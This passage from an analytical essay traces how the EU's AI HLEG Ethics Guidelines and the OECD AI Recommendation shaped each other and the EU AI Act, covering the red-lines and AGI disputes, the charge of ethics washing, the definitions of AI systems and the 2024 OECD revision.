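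Under the final text, some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other aims, so Metzinger exaggerated when he said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The group did remove a list of specific uses that were always unacceptable. That is a loss, because a company can more easily argue that its product respects dignity than that the product is not facial recognition.

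The group divided differently over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Some members wanted the Guidelines to warn of AGI and of "artificial moral agents", systems that would form their own moral judgements and act on them. Metzinger thought such scenarios very unlikely but wrong to ignore. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Smuha reports that the argument went on until the last hour of the final meeting in March 2019. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were among them.

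The section was reduced to a footnote recording that some members took these possibilities seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic". In the blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, shares Metzinger's disappointment.

Smuha says that members often did not split by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her account fits the AGI dispute, in which the two members reported to have threatened to leave were academics. But her examples are AGI and beneficence, not the red lines, where the evidence of a split between industry and the rest is stronger.

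The Recommendation contains no red lines, no list of critical concerns and no reference to AGI. It comes closest to addressing long-term risk in the preamble, which says that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee". The OECD's published account of the process does not show whether anyone in AIGO or the CDEP proposed more, but there is no sign of a public quarrel like the one in Brussels.

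### The charge of ethics washing

As soon as the Guidelines appeared, Metzinger criticised them in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints his main objections. He found the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. He argued that robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He also argued that the real purpose was to develop future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

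His conceptual objection is weaker than it sounds, because the group had already answered it by explaining that trustworthiness also depends on the people and organisations around a system. Reliable software used by an unethical government would therefore not count as trustworthy. His political objection, that companies prolong ethical debates to delay legislation, is harder to dismiss. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he extended the charge to technology companies' funding of academic research.

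Smuha replies that critics of the Guidelines' voluntary status were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never ruled out new ones. Her best evidence that the group did not want ethics to replace regulation is the June 2019 report, in which the same experts called for the EU to explore binding rules, including on the critical concerns.

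Writing the Guidelines did take time, though, and may have delayed the debate on legislation by some months without preventing it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready. They argue that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, and its member companies. Pachl, who shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, expected a difficult negotiation. The recommendations came out in June, about a month after the date given in the December draft.

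Smuha's reply does not answer the complaint about the red lines. The group could have written firm prohibitions into a voluntary text, and some of its members tried to. On legislation, she and Metzinger were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. He wanted binding, enforceable rules and thought only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was also in the AI HLEG, took a similar view in *Algorithmic accountability*. It supported the aims of the Guidelines but insisted that they could only be a first step.

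The Recommendation does not address ethics washing either. Metzinger's objection to the term "trustworthy AI" applies more strongly to it, because its preamble refers to the trustworthiness of AI systems without explaining, as the EU group does, that trustworthiness also applies to people and organisations. A government could also cite the Recommendation as a reason not to legislate, although its advice to review and adapt existing rules leaves room for new laws.

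## How EU law and the revised OECD text drew on both

The EU took the AI Act's definition of an AI system mainly from the OECD, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems mainly from the AI HLEG. The OECD revised its text in 2023 and 2024, and some of the new wording had appeared in EU documents first.

### Two definitions of an AI system

The AI HLEG published its definition of AI in a separate paper on 8 April 2019, the same day as the Guidelines. AIGO's subgroup on "What is AI" prepared the OECD's definition, which opens the Recommendation. *Defining AI*, a report by AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service for AI, reproduces both definitions.

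| Element | AI HLEG, April 2019 | OECD, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans" | "a machine-based system" |
| Purpose | "a complex goal" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| How it works | Takes in data about its environment, interprets it, reasons on it or processes it | Not described |
| Result | The "best action(s)" in the physical or digital dimension | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments" |
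| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Learning | Can use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model, and can adapt its behaviour | Not mentioned |

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence started from the Commission's 2018 definition, which referred to systems that display "intelligent behaviour". The first version of the group's paper, *A definition of AI* (2018), called intelligence a vague concept and used rationality instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal with the resources available. Its example is a cleaning system in which a camera photographs the floor, a reasoning module works out whether it is dirty, and a signal switches on a vacuum cleaner. In April 2019 the group added that a system can follow symbolic rules, which are explicit logical instructions, or learn a numeric model from data.

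The definition in the OECD Recommendation covers only the objectives people set for a system and the system's outputs. The longer version in AIGO's own paper has an extra sentence on how a system perceives its environment, builds models and uses "model inference".

A spam filter that learns from messages users have marked as junk fits both definitions. In the AI HLEG's terms, it reads each email, interprets it and chooses whether to block it. The Commission's 2018 strategy lists blocking spam as an everyday use of AI, though it may not seem a very "complex" goal. In the OECD's terms, the filter makes decisions that influence a virtual environment, the inbox. A filter with a single typed-in rule, such as deleting everything from one address, does this too, so the OECD's 2019 wording arguably covers it, along with a lot of other ordinary software.

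A text generator fits the two definitions less well. An essay is neither a recommendation nor a decision, and it is a prediction only in the technical sense that the model predicts one piece of text after another. Under the AI HLEG's definition, writing could count as an action in the digital dimension, though "deciding the best action" does not describe drafting a poem well. Both definitions also refer to a goal that someone has given the system, but the same generator can write a recipe or a contract.

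### How the definition reached the AI Act

AI Watch adopted the AI HLEG's definition as its reference. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the OECD's definition more closely, keeping its phrase about human-defined objectives and its three kinds of output. *What is “AI”?*, an article on the scope of the proposal, notes that the Commission's impact assessment refers to OECD groundwork on defining AI.

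The proposal described AI as software, as the AI HLEG had, and limited it to techniques listed in an annex. According to a Council of Europe report, the annex covered machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches. The AI HLEG had grouped AI techniques in a similar way, but many textbooks do too, so the annex is weak evidence of the group's influence.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission added a fourth kind of output, "content", as quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission: Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. The OECD added the same word two and a half years later, in November 2023.

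| Element | Commission proposal, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Software using listed techniques | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Method | The techniques in the annex | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as the OECD |
| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same as the OECD |
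| What it influences | The environments it interacts with | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as the OECD |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Systems vary | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary | "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The OECD says it added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, so the OECD had good reason to make the change regardless of the EU. But EU governments had already linked the word to generative AI in their negotiating position of December 2022, which put "generative AI systems" in brackets after "content". The OECD probably knew that the EU had used the word first, because the Commission and most EU governments took part in the committee that approved the change.

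The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", partly for "alignment with other international processes", but it does not name those processes. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 had both "physical or virtual environments" and "explicit or implicit objectives". But the Parliament had also moved towards the OECD's wording by adopting "machine-based" and the phrase on autonomy from the 2019 Recommendation, and by dropping "content", which the OECD text did not yet include. The two processes overlapped, so the Parliament may also have taken wording from OECD drafts. The origin of "infers" is just as hard to trace, because EU governments used the word in 2022 but AIGO had written about inference in 2019.

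The OECD Council adopted its new definition on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new definition. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, to provide legal certainty and gain wide acceptance.

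The OECD (2024) states in its report to ministers on the Recommendation that the Act adopted the updated definition. This is accurate except for one phrase, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the Act took from the OECD's 2019 text. In 2023 the OECD reduced that phrase to a separate remark that systems differ in autonomy. In the Act, autonomy is part of the test for an AI system, and the rules for AI systems do not apply to a product that fails it.

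The word "infers" is now the main criterion separating AI from other software. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, which rules out the filter with one typed-in rule but not the one that learns. The boundary is less clear for more elaborate rule-based systems. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the Commission accepts that an AI system can also reach decisions through "expert-defined rules".

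That reading comes from the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first issued in February of that year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises several points that matter for a text generator. A system can count as autonomous even if a person has to type in every request, it does not have to keep learning after release, and its implicit objectives can be deduced from its behaviour. The Commission also refers readers to the OECD's explanatory memorandum for an overview of an AI system's phases, so the OECD's work now also helps to interpret EU law. The OECD's 2026 printing of the Recommendation keeps the 2023 definition.

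### The seven requirements in the Act

The AI HLEG had more influence on what the Act requires. In the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems were derived from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted, and that these requirements were also largely consistent with other international principles. The Commission wrote the proposal, so its statement about the source is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two lists.

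Recital 27 of the final Act cites the Guidelines and lists all seven requirements, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It says they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account. A recital explains a law but creates no duties. The Act's articles contain the binding versions, which preserve some requirements better than others.

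| AI HLEG requirement | Closest duties for high-risk systems in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and governance of data; privacy is mostly left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Automatic logs; instructions and information for deployers |
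| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No separate duty; voluntary codes can cover environmental impact |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards |

The requirements that engineers can test or document became duties for developers, but societal and environmental wellbeing, the vaguest of the seven requirements, remained largely voluntary. This was probably sensible, because a regulator can check a log file much more easily than a system's effect on democracy.

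As the OECD notes, the Act classifies certain AI systems used in recruitment as high risk. The developer of the tool for ranking job applicants therefore has to assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and the employer has to assign people to oversee it. The Act also gives a rejected applicant rights that neither expert text could give her in 2019. She can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and can complain to a regulator.

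The Act also covers much of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted as red lines. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts military AI. The AI HLEG's June 2019 report had suggested considering rules on these subjects, and the next Commission, in which Metzinger had placed his hopes, proposed the bans.

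In its 2024 report, the OECD says countries have started to codify the OECD AI Principles into binding law, and it discusses the AI Act under that heading. This gives the OECD too much credit for the Act's substance. The principles are compatible with the Act's duties but, unlike the Act, they neither require assessment before sale nor prohibit any uses.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

Ministers adopted a broader revision of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. The April report gives the reasons for most of the changes, so readers can check whether wording that looks European came from European sources.

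The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The revised text changed this to capacity for "human agency and oversight", the exact name of the AI HLEG's first requirement. The report does not mention the AI HLEG here. The OECD made the change because people might misuse AI systems or use them for purposes their makers had not intended. By 2024 the phrase was common in AI policy, so the OECD may well have used it without consulting the Guidelines. If so, the AI HLEG influenced the wording only indirectly, by having helped to make the phrase common.

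The new phrase may also require less human involvement in individual cases. "Human determination" suggests that a person decides, while "oversight" could mean that a recruiter supervises the ranking tool without reviewing each rejection.

Under another new clause in the OECD's 2024 text, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This partly fills a gap in the 2019 OECD text, which allowed an operator to retire a system but did not specify when. The Act's human oversight rules also provide for overriding a system's output and stopping the system, but the OECD traces its clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI at the summit the UK held in November 2023. The 2019 Guidelines had mentioned such long-term risks only in a footnote.

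The clearest case of alignment with the EU is a minor change in which the OECD added the word "privacy" to the heading of the second principle, which already covered the subject. According to the report, the aim was to match the EU's priorities, as set out in the draft AI Act, and those of OECD and G7 governments. The change was also meant to match practical guidance such as the US standards agency's risk framework.

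Other changes brought the texts closer without any sign of borrowing. The OECD's first principle now refers to environmental sustainability, as the AI HLEG's sixth requirement does, because the OECD thought the subject had become more important. The OECD also moved traceability and risk management from robustness to accountability because it concluded that they apply to all the principles. The AI HLEG had put traceability under transparency, so the two texts still differ on where it belongs.

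The revision added more detail on what companies should explain, including the sources of a system's data. In 2019 the information was supposed to enable the people affected to understand an outcome, but now companies should provide the plain-language explanation "where feasible and useful". Under the revised principle, the rejected applicant should receive more information, but the employer can more easily justify withholding it.

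Governments had told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. Several also thought the principles were not enough without further steps such as regulation. By then the EU had almost finished its own regulation, and it joined the Recommendation at the meeting where the OECD adopted the revision.

### The EU becomes an adherent

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, formerly the CDEP, approved the revised text on 4 April 2024. On 19 April the Commission sent it to the EU governments in the Council of the European Union and told them that, if they approved, it intended to declare the EU's adherence at the OECD's ministerial meeting on 2 and 3 May. The Council's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that national delegations examined the text on 23 April and had no reservations about the substance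 or the procedure. A note of the same day proposed that the Council approve adherence as an "A" item, which ministers normally adopt without debate.

Adherence also depended on the OECD secretariat accepting a declaration that the Commission would issue on the EU's behalf. On 3 May the OECD (2024) announced that the Recommendation had "47 adherents now including the EU". The Council must therefore have given its approval within ten days.

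The number is consistent with the OECD's December 2023 count of 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. They included 24 of the EU's 27 member states, all except Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. The EU's adherence thus brought in few new countries, but it committed the Commission and the other EU institutions to principles that the Commission had merely endorsed in 2019.

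Adhering to the Recommendation brought the EU's AI policy within the scope of the OECD's reports on how adherents are implementing it. The next report is due by May 2029. Adherence created no new legal duties, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, goes much further than the Recommendation.
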